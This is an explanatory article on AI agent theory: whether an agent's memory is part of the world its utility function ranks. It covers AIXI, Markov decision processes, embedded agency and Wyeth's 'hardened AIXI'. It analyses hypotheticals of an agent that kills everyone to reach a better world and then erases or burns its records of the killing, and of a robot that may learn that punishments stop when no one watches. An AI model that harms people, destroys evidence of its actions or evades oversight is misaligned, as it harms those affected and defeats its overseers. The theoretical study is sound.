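# Whether an agent's memory is part of the world its utility function ranks

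## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Most agents also have a memory, which they consult before they act. Researchers who build formal models of agents disagree about whether that memory is part of the world. Some treat it as a part that actions and accidents can change, while others treat it as something separate that cannot be changed. The difference matters once an agent could change its own memory, because a utility function that ranks worlds may then also rank what the agent remembers.

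The problem arises in a case from a 2018 comment on *Utility versus Reward function*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong about when two common ways of giving an agent a goal lead to the same behaviour. The commenter imagined two worlds, w1 and w2. World w2 is better, but moving to it from w1 is bad because that means killing everyone and replacing them with different, happier people. Suppose the agent's utility function ranks the worlds the same way whatever the agent's current state. The commenter thought that such an agent would always make the move and then erase its memory of the past, but expected an agent with a reward function to act correctly.

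If w2 has the higher number and the route to it doesn't affect that number, a maximiser will move there. It is harder to explain why the agent would then erase its memory. Once in w2, it gains by doing so only if a w2 in which it remembers the killing has a lower number than a w2 in which it does not, and whether that is possible depends on what "world" covers. Armstrong defines a world broadly, to include everything the agent has ever observed, since the agent is part of the world. On that definition, a w2 where the agent started and a w2 that it reached by killing are different worlds, and a utility function may give them different numbers. The reader seems to use w2 to mean a state the world can be in at a given moment, however it got there.

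### Agents, histories and memories

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands and legs; a program may do both through files and network traffic. A *percept* is what the agent takes in at a given instant, and an *action* is what it does. Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

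A *policy* is the rule that determines an agent's next action from what has happened so far (or the probability of each action, if the agent chooses partly at random). One policy for the vacuum cleaner is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise go to the other square. That policy uses only the present percept, but many others depend on earlier ones too. For example, a driver who wants to know whether the car in front is braking may have to compare how its lights look now with how they looked a moment ago. Russell and Norvig point out that a program receives only the current percept from the environment, so it has to store earlier percepts itself if its actions depend on them.

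An agent's *history* is the full sequence of its actions and percepts up to a given time, whether or not it still remembers them. Its *memory state*, a term from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, is what it has stored at a given moment and bases its next action on. Their paper *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* starts from idealised agents, whose history and memory state coincide because they have unlimited storage and keep everything. The two differ in any agent that forgets. *Erasure* is an act or event that removes information from the memory state but leaves the history unchanged.

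A *world-state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and a *world-history* is the sequence of all world-states from start to end. A description called "complete" may or may not include the agent's memory. Russell and Norvig give the example of two taxis at the same spot at the same time, one driving home and the other driving to a different destination. The world-states in the two cases differ only if they include the agent's memory, because that is where the destination is stored.

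Two runs of the vacuum cleaner show how these terms differ. In one run, both squares start clean, and the machine waits one step and then moves from A to B. In the other, A starts dirty, and the machine sucks up the dirt and then moves to B. Both runs end with two clean squares and the machine on B, so the final world-states, memory excluded, are identical, but the histories differ. If the machine stores its percepts, the memory states differ too, and so do the final world-states with memory included. If the store is then wiped in both runs, the final world-states become identical even with memory included, but the histories and world-histories still differ.

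In a real room there would be other traces, such as the contents of the dust bag, and a complete description would have to list them. The two-world case implicitly excludes such traces. Killing a whole population would leave plenty of evidence besides one agent's memory, but the puzzle arises only if that memory is the only difference between a w2 with a murderous past and a w2 without one.

### Reward and utility

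Armstrong defines a *reward function* on histories. After each action and percept, the agent receives a number that depends on that percept and everything before it. He defines a *utility function* on worlds. The agent can make some worlds more likely than others, but it never receives any utility.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has an example that shows why the reader trusted the reward function. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery charge is either high or low. When the charge is low, the robot can return to its base and recharge, which earns a reward of 0, or keep searching and risk a flat battery. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. Both routes take the charge from low to high. The reward function can distinguish them because it assigns a number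 to the step, whereas a rule that scores only the final charge level would score them the same.

The move from w1 to w2 works the same way. A designer can put a heavy penalty on the step in which the agent kills. Later happiness in w2 does not remove that penalty from the total, but it can outweigh a penalty that is too small. A reward function that only rewards happy people at each step would also favour the killing, given enough time in w2. So the reader's confidence in reward functions is justified only if the reward function is written to penalise the move, and a utility function can penalise it too, provided its input includes the move. Armstrong's theorems give the conditions under which one kind of function can replace the other.

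### The player and the robot with its notes

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He need not think about himself, since he is not in the game. If his character dies and the level restarts, he still remembers the last attempt, because no sequence of button presses can change his memory. This is a *Cartesian model*, named after Descartes's separation of mind and body, in which agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and percepts. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward over all computable environments, given its full history. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist in the sense that nothing in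 the environment can overwrite its fixed policy.

In the other picture, the *embedded model*, some or all of the agent (its memory, its code or the computation itself) is part of the environment. For example, a robot might sort parts at a table and keep its notes on slips of paper beside them. Before each action, it reads the slips to find out which trays it has already checked. The slips are its memory, but a draught can carry one off, a colleague can add a false one, and the robot's own arm can knock them all into the bin. Moving the notes to a chip in the robot's casing would make them harder to reach, but the chip would still be part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant's counterpart to Alexei is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Orseau and Ring take this to be the normal condition of any real agent, whose memory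 is part of the environment, which can therefore modify it.

People keep memories in the world all the time. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) mention a string tied around a finger and discuss Alice, who folds the corner of a page to mark her place and unfolds it when she reads on. If someone else unfolds it first, she has lost her place, whatever the state of her brain. They also measured how much such marks can reduce the internal capacity an agent needs. In a simulated grid of 13 by 13 cells, a simple learning program with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path to a hidden goal collected more reward than a program of the same design with 64 weights per action and no visible path. The experimenters drew that path themselves, but they report that a trail the agent leaves behind can also have this effect.

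Alice's memory is partly in her head and partly in the book, and formal models can also divide an agent's memory this way. Martin and colleagues' programs keep their learned weights inside the agent and find their trails outside it. In Orseau and Ring's paper on memory, the environment can modify the agent's memory but not its code. They call an environment that writes the agent's next memory state a *memory-modifying environment*. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) goes further by treating the agent's inputs, outputs and internal state as portions of the environment's own state, and the environment's dynamics carry out every update.

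Physics does not dictate where a modeller should draw the line between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's motors and sensors even though they are inside its body. The boundary, they write, "represents the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge." By that rule, slips of paper that anyone can move would belong to the environment. It is less clear that a memory chip would belong to the agent, since heat, a magnet or a technician can alter it. Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent that does not recognise that something else might alter its memory may tend toward very risky behaviour.

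### Where memory sits and what utility ranks

Anyone modeling an agent with a goal has to choose where to put the agent's memory and what the utility function ranks. Expected utility theory leaves the second choice open. The theorem usually cited for it, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, requires a set of outcomes over which the agent has preferences, and an outcome can be either a world-state or an entire world-history. Writers on AI often mean world-states without saying so. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* explicitly distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from every other kind of preference.

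Three kinds of utility function matter for memory erasure. *State-based utility* ranks world-states at one moment, and its user must specify whether those states include the agent's memory. *History-based utility* ranks what actually happened over time. *Memory-based utility* depends only on the agent's memory state, whether or not that memory is true.

Russell and Norvig warn against anything like the last of these. They want designers to score an agent on the sequence of environment states, not the agent's own states, because an agent scored on its opinion of its own performance could get a perfect score "simply by deluding itself". That advice is easy to follow in a Cartesian model, but in an embedded model the agent's states are among the environment's states, so the designer has to specify which parts of the world the score should ignore.

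Where a model places the agent's memory does not determine what its utility function takes as input. Orseau and Ring's models all put the memory within the environment's reach, but their utility functions take different inputs. In one version of the space-time paper, utility depends on the whole sequence of interactions. In an example from the same paper, the world is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and utility is 1 while a certain pattern in the agent's body survives and 0 afterwards. This utility function is state-based, and the state includes the agent. In the last part of the memory paper, utility depends on the environment's latest output, which is also the agent's next memory state.

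In a Cartesian model with perfect memory, history-based and memory-based utility are equivalent. The memory state is the history, so a function of what the agent remembers is also a function of what happened. The two can differ only if the memory can be incomplete or false. That may be why researchers using the standard framework rarely have to specify which one they mean.

Both choices matter for the agent that has just moved to w2. If its memory lies outside the environment, as Alexei's does, the agent may still kill everyone, but it cannot carry out the second half of the plan, because no action of its own will make it forget. If its memory lies on the table with the parts, the agent can erase it, and whether erasing improves the outcome depends on what the utility function takes as input. A history-based function that counts the killing as bad rates that part of the past just as low after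 the erasure as before. A memory-based function can use only the notes that remain. With a state-based function, the result depends on whether the world-state includes the agent's memory and, if it does, on how the function ranks a w2 with the memory of the killing against a w2 without it.

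## Where do AIXI and standard reinforcement learning keep the agent's memory?

In both AIXI and standard reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), memory is part of the agent rather than its environment. AIXI keeps its entire history, while a practical program keeps a summary small enough for a computer to store. The equations that define these agents show what an action can do to that memory and whether the memory can affect the reward.

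### AIXI's equation

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a* and gets back a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. Let *h* be its history so far. The value of *h* is the total reward AIXI can expect from then until the end of its life if it chooses every action as well as possible:

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(hae)\,\bigr]$$

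This equation is the one-line definition in Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), rewritten one cycle at a time, apart from a technicality about programs that stop producing output. The bracket contains the reward in the new percept plus the value of *hae*, the old history with the new action and percept appended. The sum averages the bracket over every possible next percept, and AIXI takes the action with the highest average. Because *V* also appears on the right, the equation expands into a tree of alternating choices and averages that extends to the last cycle, after which the value is zero.

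The symbol ξ stands for the probability AIXI gives to percept *e* after history *h* and action *a*. To find it, AIXI considers every program that might be generating its percepts, discards those whose output conflicts with any percept so far, and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler programs count for more. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, and Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory than an algorithm.

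Memory enters the equation only as *h*, and every probability in it is conditional on *h*. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) writes such a probability as the probability of all the percepts including the new one, divided by the probability of all the percepts before it. Nothing in the equation shortens *h*; each step only adds an action and a percept to the end. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) adds the condition that an action does not affect earlier observations. In Hutter's words, AIXI "stores the entire interaction history and has perfect memory".

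### A button marked "erase"

Suppose a prize is behind either the left or the right door. In the first cycle, a screen shows the correct side, L or R. In the second, the agent can press an "erase" button, which permanently blanks the screen. In the third, the agent opens a door and gets a reward of 1 if the prize is there. Consider only two programs of equal length, one for each position of the prize.

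At the start, AIXI gives each program a probability of ½. The screen shows L, which rules out the right-door program. Pressing "erase" adds the press and a blank screen to the history. Both programs would have produced a blank screen, but the right-door program still conflicts with the L in the first cycle, so AIXI opens the left door, certain of its reward. An agent whose only record was the screen would again give each program a probability of ½.

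So the button changes future percepts at most. AIXI might still press it, for example if blank screens came with a high reward. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose actions control its limbs, a loudspeaker and possibly "other internal functions". If one of those functions wiped a disk, the wipe would likewise be one more action in the equation, followed by one more percept. This doesn't settle whether AIXI could foresee what the wipe would do to a physical robot.

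The history can stop, however, because some programs produce a few percepts and then nothing more. This can be interpreted as meaning that the agent may die. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the first cycle's reward is weighted by ½ and each later cycle's by half the previous weight, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth ⅔. An agent that dies loses its future rewards, but those it has already received still count.

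Wyeth and Hutter also show that AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function of the history instead of the sum of rewards. Continuity roughly means that what happens very late can make only a small difference to utility. Without some such condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if the first use of a certain action gives utility 1 − 1/*t* in cycle *t*, and later uses give nothing, it is always better to wait another cycle. A designer can assign lower utility to histories in which the agent kills someone, but the penalty has to shrink towards zero the later the killing happens. If the agent presses "erase" afterwards, the history gets longer but still contains the killing. But utility depends only on the history, so a killing that leaves no mark on the agent's actions or percepts cannot lower it.

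### Markov decision processes

Much of reinforcement learning uses a more restricted model, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability *P* of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, and a reward *r* for each such step. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr]$$

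where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. The equation has the same shape as AIXI's, with a state in place of the history. A history never repeats, but a state can. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot goes from a high charge to a low one and back again, and a high charge has the same value each time, whatever the robot remembers.

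The state *s* describes the world excluding the agent's memory, and no other symbol in the equation stands for memory. Once the robot has worked out the best action for each charge level, it doesn't need to remember past charge levels. While it is still learning, it has to store its estimates somewhere, but they are not part of *s*.

A designer who adds "erase" to the robot's actions has to specify what it does to the battery. If it has no effect, the robot ends up in the same state as if it had waited, and any difference in reward comes from a number the designer attached to the action itself. A designer who wants the robot's memory to matter can add it to the state, and the reward can then depend on it as it does on the charge. If the state contains no record of a killing, an MDP reward can penalise the killing when it happens but cannot depend on it later, which limits the goals about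 the past that the reward can express.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. Suppose the robot has a warning beep instead of a gauge, and the beep sounds 90% of the time when the charge is low and 20% of the time when it is high. If both levels were equally likely beforehand, a beep raises the probability of a low charge to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

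This probability is the robot's *belief*. It captures everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so the robot can choose as well with the belief as it could with the full history. The reward depends on the battery's actual charge even when the belief is wrong, so a robot that is confident of a high charge and runs out of power still gets the −3.

The robot computes each new belief from the old one, its action and the new observation. An action can make the belief less certain, but only by changing the world. If the robot swaps in a battery from a mixed box, its belief goes back to ½, but it loses no information it could still use, because the beep was about the old battery.

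### Agents that keep a summary

Real programs cannot store an endless history, and often cannot store an exact belief. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a policy, and a rule that computes the next internal state from the current one, the last action and the new observation. The internal state covers everything about the agent, including its memory, weights and rules, and is separate from the environment's state.

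An agent of this kind has to forget, because it has more possible histories than internal states. Its designer could write the rule so that an action called "erase" returns the agent to its starting state. This qualifies the claim that no action can alter an agent's memory in the standard framework. No action can shorten the history, but an action can empty the summary if the agent's rule provides for it. The environment can influence the summary only through the observations it sends. Abel and colleagues define reward as a function of the history, so a reset would not change the reward for anything that had already happened.

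*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) keeps utility and memory apart in the same way. It gives each goal a utility *u*(*s*, *s′*) for every transition between states of the environment. The memory *M* is a separate function of the history, and the policy depends on the past only through *M*. The agent operates in one of several possible domains that respond differently to its actions, and it is not told which.

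Their first theorem gives conditions under which such an agent has to remember something. For example, a delivery robot might come to a fork that looks the same in two buildings, but where it should turn left in one and right in the other. Suppose that every near-optimal policy is sure to reach the fork, and that a wrong turn lowers the value, measured from the start of the run, by at least 0.4. If the robot falls short of the best possible value by at most 0.04 in each building, it can take the wrong turn at most 10% of the time in either. So it turns left at least 90% of the time in the first building and at most 10% in the second. Its turn depends only on its goal and its memory, so its memory must differ too. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions of memory states to 1 for no overlap, the distributions in the two buildings must be at least 0.8 apart.

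Wiping the robot's memory at the fork would leave the robot in the same blank state in both buildings. It would then turn left with the same probability in both, so in at least one of them it would be wrong at least half the time, which would lower its expected utility there by 0.2 or more. The utility of the steps it has already taken would not change. In this model, memory is valuable because it leads to better actions, and *u* never ranks it directly.

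Yamin and colleagues contrast the theorem with POMDP theory, which shows that a belief is enough for the best policy. They show that any policy close enough to the best must keep certain information, whether or not it stores anything like a belief. In a second theorem, they show that if a memory can predict the values of a rich set of one-step test goals well enough, it can also be used to reconstruct approximately how the environment responds to each action at that point.

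### When reward depends on the agent's own state

In other models, the reward depends partly on the agent's memory. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) divides what an agent stores into three parts. The *aleatoric state* records the agent's present situation, the *epistemic state* records what it has learned about the environment, and the *algorithmic state* records things like the reading of its internal clock. The agent computes its own reward from the aleatoric state, its latest action and the latest observation. Earlier events can affect the reward only if the aleatoric state records them.

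One example is a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays a dollar on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per time step while a customer is there, and slow service costs nothing. The aleatoric state is 1 if a customer is present and 0 if not, and the agent updates it from the arrivals and departures it observes.

As long as that one digit is right, the computed reward equals the station's real profit. But suppose a fault resets the digit to 0 while a customer is at the counter, and the agent then uses the fast service. The station spends 50 cents, but the agent records no cost if its reward rule uses the digit to tell whether anyone was there. The agent computes the dollar paid on arrival from its latest observation, but the cost it computes for fast service depends on its memory, even though that memory is inside a Cartesian agent. Dong and colleagues don't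 consider such faults. In their model, the agent observes every arrival and departure and applies a fixed rule, so the digit is never wrong.

The station also depends on a longer history than the digit does. How often customers arrive depends on the longest service time among the last dozen served, because slow service hurts the station's reputation. Always serving fast earns the maximum of 50 cents per step. In 200 simulations, Dong and colleagues' agent came to do better on average than always serving slowly. It learned that its choices affected later arrivals, even though the record of past service times was in the environment and not in the agent's aleatoric state.

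### Notes left in the world

Martin and colleagues define this kind of outside record formally. An observation *o* is an *artifact* of a different observation *o′* if, whenever the agent sees *o*, it must already have seen *o′*. For example, when Alice sees a folded page, she must already have seen it unfolded. In slides from May 2026, they also require the artifact to occur at some point, which rules out observations that meet the definition only because they never occur.

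The definition allows artifacts to be erased but not forged. If a stranger unfolds Alice's page, she never sees the fold, so the condition still holds. If a stranger might fold a page she has never seen, a fold no longer proves that she has seen the page, so it is not an artifact.

From this they prove the *Artifact Reduction Theorem*, which says that if a history contains an artifact, one can remove an observation from it and predict the next observation just as well. They measure predictive power with *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The full history's mutual information with the next observation equals the shortened history's, plus whatever the removed observation adds. The removed observation adds nothing, because the artifact already implies it. The proof assumes the artifact establishes both that the removed observation occurred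 and when, which is a stronger condition than the definition states.

In the grid experiments, the program's input was a noisy black-and-white image of the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the hidden goal and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for the simpler of two program designs, by number of adjustable weights per action.

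| What the program could see | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| A random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Martin and colleagues count memory as externalised when a smaller program with marks does at least as well as a larger one without them. Even landmarks meet this test, since a program with 256 weights and landmarks did better than one with 400 weights and no landmarks. They take this as evidence that the programs do more than follow paths. But landmarks contain no record of what the program has done, so part of the effect may be that marks make it easier for the program to tell where it is.

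The last row is the closest to a real note, because the program made the marks itself. It passes the test at 256 weights, but the 400-weight program it was compared with did worse than the 256-weight program without a path. When both programs had 256 weights, the trail added 757, with a standard error of about 530, so the gain could be chance.

In that experiment the environment also cleared random pixels of the trail at every step. This did not directly affect reward, which came only from reaching the goal. A different utility function could rank the trail itself, because it is part of the environment's state. Suppose a robot has left breadcrumbs to find its way home and must now decide whether to sweep them up. Its utility function ranks the final world-state, which includes the crumbs but not the robot's internal memory. Being home is worth 5 and a clean floor is worth 3. With the crumbs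 it has a 90% chance of getting home, and without them 50%. Leaving them gives an expected utility of 4.5, and sweeping them up gives 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, so the robot sweeps them up. If a clean floor were worth only 1, it would leave them.

If the crumbs were the robot's only record of the route, sweeping them up erases that memory and improves the expected outcome. This happens in a Cartesian model because the robot had put part of its memory in the environment. Similarly, if the agent in w2 has its only record of the killing in a diary, and its utility function ranks w2 higher without the diary, it gains by burning the diary and then no longer remembers what it did. AIXI could burn a diary too, but it would still have the percepts from writing it.

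## Can AIXI foresee damage to its own memory?

Suppose an engineer builds a robot that runs a very good approximation of AIXI and keeps its history on a disk. A magnet can wipe the disk, even though nothing in AIXI's equation can shorten the history. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that such a robot could not foresee what the wipe would do to it, however much it had learned about magnets and disks. The piece is a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who gives some of the best replies to this argument. Others come from readers and from people who work on AIXI.

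### Bensinger's argument

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and produce its percepts as output. Such a program can describe a disk, a magnet and the magnet's effect on the disk. It doesn't determine how AIXI will choose its next action, because the equation already specifies that AIXI will have its whole history and take the best action given all of it. In Bensinger's words, AIXI doesn't know that its behaviour depends on "a changeable, material object implementing its memories".

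The two doors from the last section show how this could lead AIXI to choose badly. The screen has shown L, so a prize worth 1 is behind the left door. On its way there, the robot can pick up a coin worth 0.1, but the coin lies beside a magnet that will wipe the disk (though not the robot's software, which includes the rules of the game). AIXI plans to open the left door afterwards, so it values taking the coin at 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and leaving it at 1, and the robot takes the coin. The robot then reaches the doors with no record of the L and has to guess, so taking the coin is actually worth only 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

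Xia first replies that the robot lacks data. Engineers could add a scanner that reports the state of each of the robot's transistors as a 0 or a 1. The robot would then learn how its circuits are laid out and how their states correlate with what it sees and does. Bensinger accepts that the robot would learn this but denies that the knowledge would help. The robot might predict that the scanner will print garbage once the magnet comes near, but that is a prediction about a percept. When the robot plans, it adds the garbage to a history that still contains the L.

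Nate Soares made the same point in the discussion of his post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. He was writing about AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. He wrote that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its working memory match its reasoning, but it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with them.

Losing memory is a harder case for AIXI than dying. Bensinger also argued that AIXI could not expect its percepts to end, but Wyeth and Hutter's example of an action that may end the interaction shows that it can. Their example doesn't cover the magnet that wipes the robot's memory, because the robot would still receive percepts and choose actions afterward, but with less information.

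### Can a hypothesis contain the robot?

V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, disputed the premise. Some of AIXI's programs read one more action, ignore all later ones and hand control to a simulated robot inside the program. If that action damages the simulated robot, later rewards fall. Such a program could predict that a robot with its memory wiped will guess at the doors, and would assign taking the coin a value of 0.6.

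AIXI can therefore represent the consequences of a wipe indirectly, through programs that ignore its actions. Whether it foresees them depends on how much weight it gives those programs, and V_V also asked how it would learn to give them a high weight. Cole Wyeth has since given a reason to doubt that it would. A program that ignores AIXI's actions has to predict them from the physics of the robot, which is very hard because no program AIXI considers can reproduce AIXI exactly. An ordinary program receives the actions as input. As long as the robot works reliably, its experience therefore favours the ordinary programs.

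Another commenter, Cyan, argued to Soares that AIXI would come to favour programs that simulate the whole physical world, including the robot, but found an obstacle while working through the details. AIXI runs the simulation one step at a time and at each step inserts the action it is considering, regardless of what the simulated circuits would have done. Damage to those circuits can therefore change the next percept but not the next choice. Bensinger similarly says that AIXI can consider every way the world could be, but not all of its own possible locations in that world.

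### Training and self-observation

Xia next proposes training the robot with rewards. Hutter has suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a button when it does well, and a second button could punish it. If the trainer takes away 0.2 whenever the robot approaches a magnet, the robot calculates that taking the coin is worth 0.9 and leaves it alone, without needing to understand why. The trainer could also let it experience harmless damage, such as a magnet on a fuse that slows its right arm.

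Bensinger objects that the trainer can punish only what the trainer recognises as dangerous. Bensinger also argues that the robot is learning what makes a person press a button, so it may notice that the punishments stop when nobody is there, and test whether magnets are then worth visiting. First-hand experience is also a poor way to learn about memory tampering, because the robot may then forget that it happened. Xia answers that the trainer can punish the robot for approaching a danger and stop it before it does any harm. That seems right for dangers the trainer knows about and can foresee.

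Wyeth reports that Hutter thinks the difficulty won't matter in practice. Through its camera, the robot sees its hand holding a pen and reads what the hand has written, and it builds a model of its hardware from many such observations. People believed for centuries that they had immaterial souls, but they still mostly kept their bodies safe.

One answer is that people feel pain, which discourages them from damaging their bodies whatever they believe about souls. A designer can copy this by connecting damage sensors to the reward. For memory, the scanner could lower the reward whenever the disk gets too hot. But this is still training, with a sensor in place of the trainer, and it covers only dangers the sensor can detect. Wyeth also summarizes Hutter's view as being that the robot will model its hardware "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits", which is very close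 to the part at issue here.

The robot might also learn from others like it. A commenter called matheist imagined several AIXItl robots in a room, each able to read the others' percepts. An anvil falls on one, the rest read garbage from it, and they conclude that they should avoid anvils. Similarly, they could watch a wiped robot guess at the doors. But each robot would have to conclude that it works as the others do, and Bensinger argues that it cannot represent this. Another commenter replied that to a surviving robot, the destruction of its twin is just one more input.

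### Wyeth's repair

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. Plain AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It never learns to predict its own mistakes because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 3 for lifting a drum in a radioactive room, −5 for dropping it, and 1 for a job elsewhere. Radiation turns half of the robot's decisions to lift into drops before the robot records its action. In its record, lifting therefore earned 3 every time and dropping lost 5 every time. Plain AIXI concludes that it should enter the room and lift the drum.

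Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI". It ignores the record of its actions and works out its past choices again:

1. It fixes a rule for breaking ties, so that each history leads to exactly one choice.
2. From the empty history, it computes its first choice.
3. It adds the first stored percept to that choice, computes the second choice, and continues in this way up to the present.
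4. It then takes the action that plain AIXI would take after this reconstructed history of computed choices and stored percepts.

If the robot can see itself, its percepts show what its body did. When it computes "lift" and the camera shows a drop, it treats the drop as one way the world responds to a decision to lift. The hardened robot learns that deciding to lift in a radioactive room earns 3 half the time and loses 5 half the time, for an average of −1, so it works elsewhere.

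Wyeth compares plain AIXI to someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. Hardened AIXI assumes that it held the controller all along, so if the character moved the wrong way, it concludes that the game sometimes changes the player's input.

The theorem makes this exact. Let μ be an environment, and let *f* be the interference: the probability that the body performs each possible action, given the agent's choice and what has happened so far. Let μ<sub>f</sub> be an altered environment that takes the agent's choice, applies *f* to it, and responds as μ would to the result. Then for every sequence of percepts *e*₁…*e*ₜ,

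$$P(e_1 \ldots e_t \mid \text{hardened AIXI with interference } f,\ \text{in } \mu) \;=\; P(e_1 \ldots e_t \mid \text{plain AIXI without interference},\ \text{in } \mu_f)$$

The proof is mostly routine. On both sides, the percepts so far determine the same choice, *f* turns that choice into an action, and μ responds to the action. Both probabilities are therefore the same product, summed over the actions the body might have performed, and the expected rewards are equal too. The two sides differ only in whether *f* counts as part of the agent or part of the environment.

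This helps because AIXI can already handle altered environments. A world in which the left button starts to work like the right one after cycle 718 is still computable. If *f* is computable, AIXI has a hypothesis for it and can learn it like any other. Wyeth suggests that engineers first tamper harmlessly with the robot's circuits while AIXI watches. AIXI would learn how physical events interfere with its actions, infer that a falling anvil would do so permanently, and avoid anvils, even though it cannot believe that its choices depend on its circuits.

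Wyeth cautions that a real robot only approximates AIXI's choices. After an upgrade, it would compute better choices than it did before, so it might count its old mistakes as interference and seek still more computing power to reduce that interference. He has not been able to prove whether this would happen. He has since turned to agents that predict their own actions, and he and Hutter study a related version in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

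### If the percepts are missing

Hardened AIXI never reads the record of its actions, so wiping that record does it no harm. But it depends entirely on its stored percepts, which the theorem assumes are intact. The claims that follow about erased percepts are inferred from the agent's definition, and Wyeth does not prove them.

Suppose the robot sees the L, opens the left door, watches its arm do so and collects the prize. A magnet then erases the entry with the L but nothing else on the disk. When the robot recomputes its past choices, it finds no clue to where the prize was, and its tie-breaking rule happens to pick the door on the right. The camera entry shows the left door opening, which the robot takes as evidence that something interfered with its arm, although the arm did what the robot had chosen.

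The theorem cannot cover this case, because the same percepts appear on both sides of the equation and the agent keeps them all. No environment AIXI can consider changes a percept after the agent has received it. AIXI can handle a faulty camera, because a percept that is wrong when it arrives is still a percept from some possible environment.

The repair may still work if the memory loss is temporary. Suppose the engineers make a backup, wipe the disk, let the robot run for an hour, and then restore its percepts, including those from the missing hour. The robot now computes what it would have done with a full memory, compares that with the camera's record, and finds that its actions often went wrong after the magnet came near. If the errors follow a pattern that a program can capture, the robot can learn to expect them. At the doors, it would then value taking the coin at about 0.6 and leave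 the coin. It would be protecting its actions from interference without knowing that it had ever lost its memory.

An agent can want to forget only if it can plan for a future in which it remembers less. Plain AIXI makes no such plans, so in the w2 case it would not wipe the disk to get rid of the killing. It also lacks the right reason to protect the disk. A trained robot avoids magnets because they bring punishment, and a hardened robot avoids them because they seem to misdirect its arm. Either robot might still wipe the disk for another goal. Suppose a robot earns rewards for saving electricity and discovers that blank storage cells use less of it. If nothing in its experience has linked blanking the cells to lower rewards or misdirected actions, it will blank them all, expecting to remember everything afterwards.

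## What can be proved when the environment can rewrite an agent's memory?

AIXI's equation has no term for a change to the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring change the model so that the environment writes the agent's memory. They ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could notice a change to its memory, and what kind of policy it would need if it couldn't.

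### Memory as the environment's output

In the ordinary model, the environment's output at each step is one observation *o*, which the agent adds to its history. Orseau and Ring replace this with a single rule:

$$m_{t+1} = o_t$$

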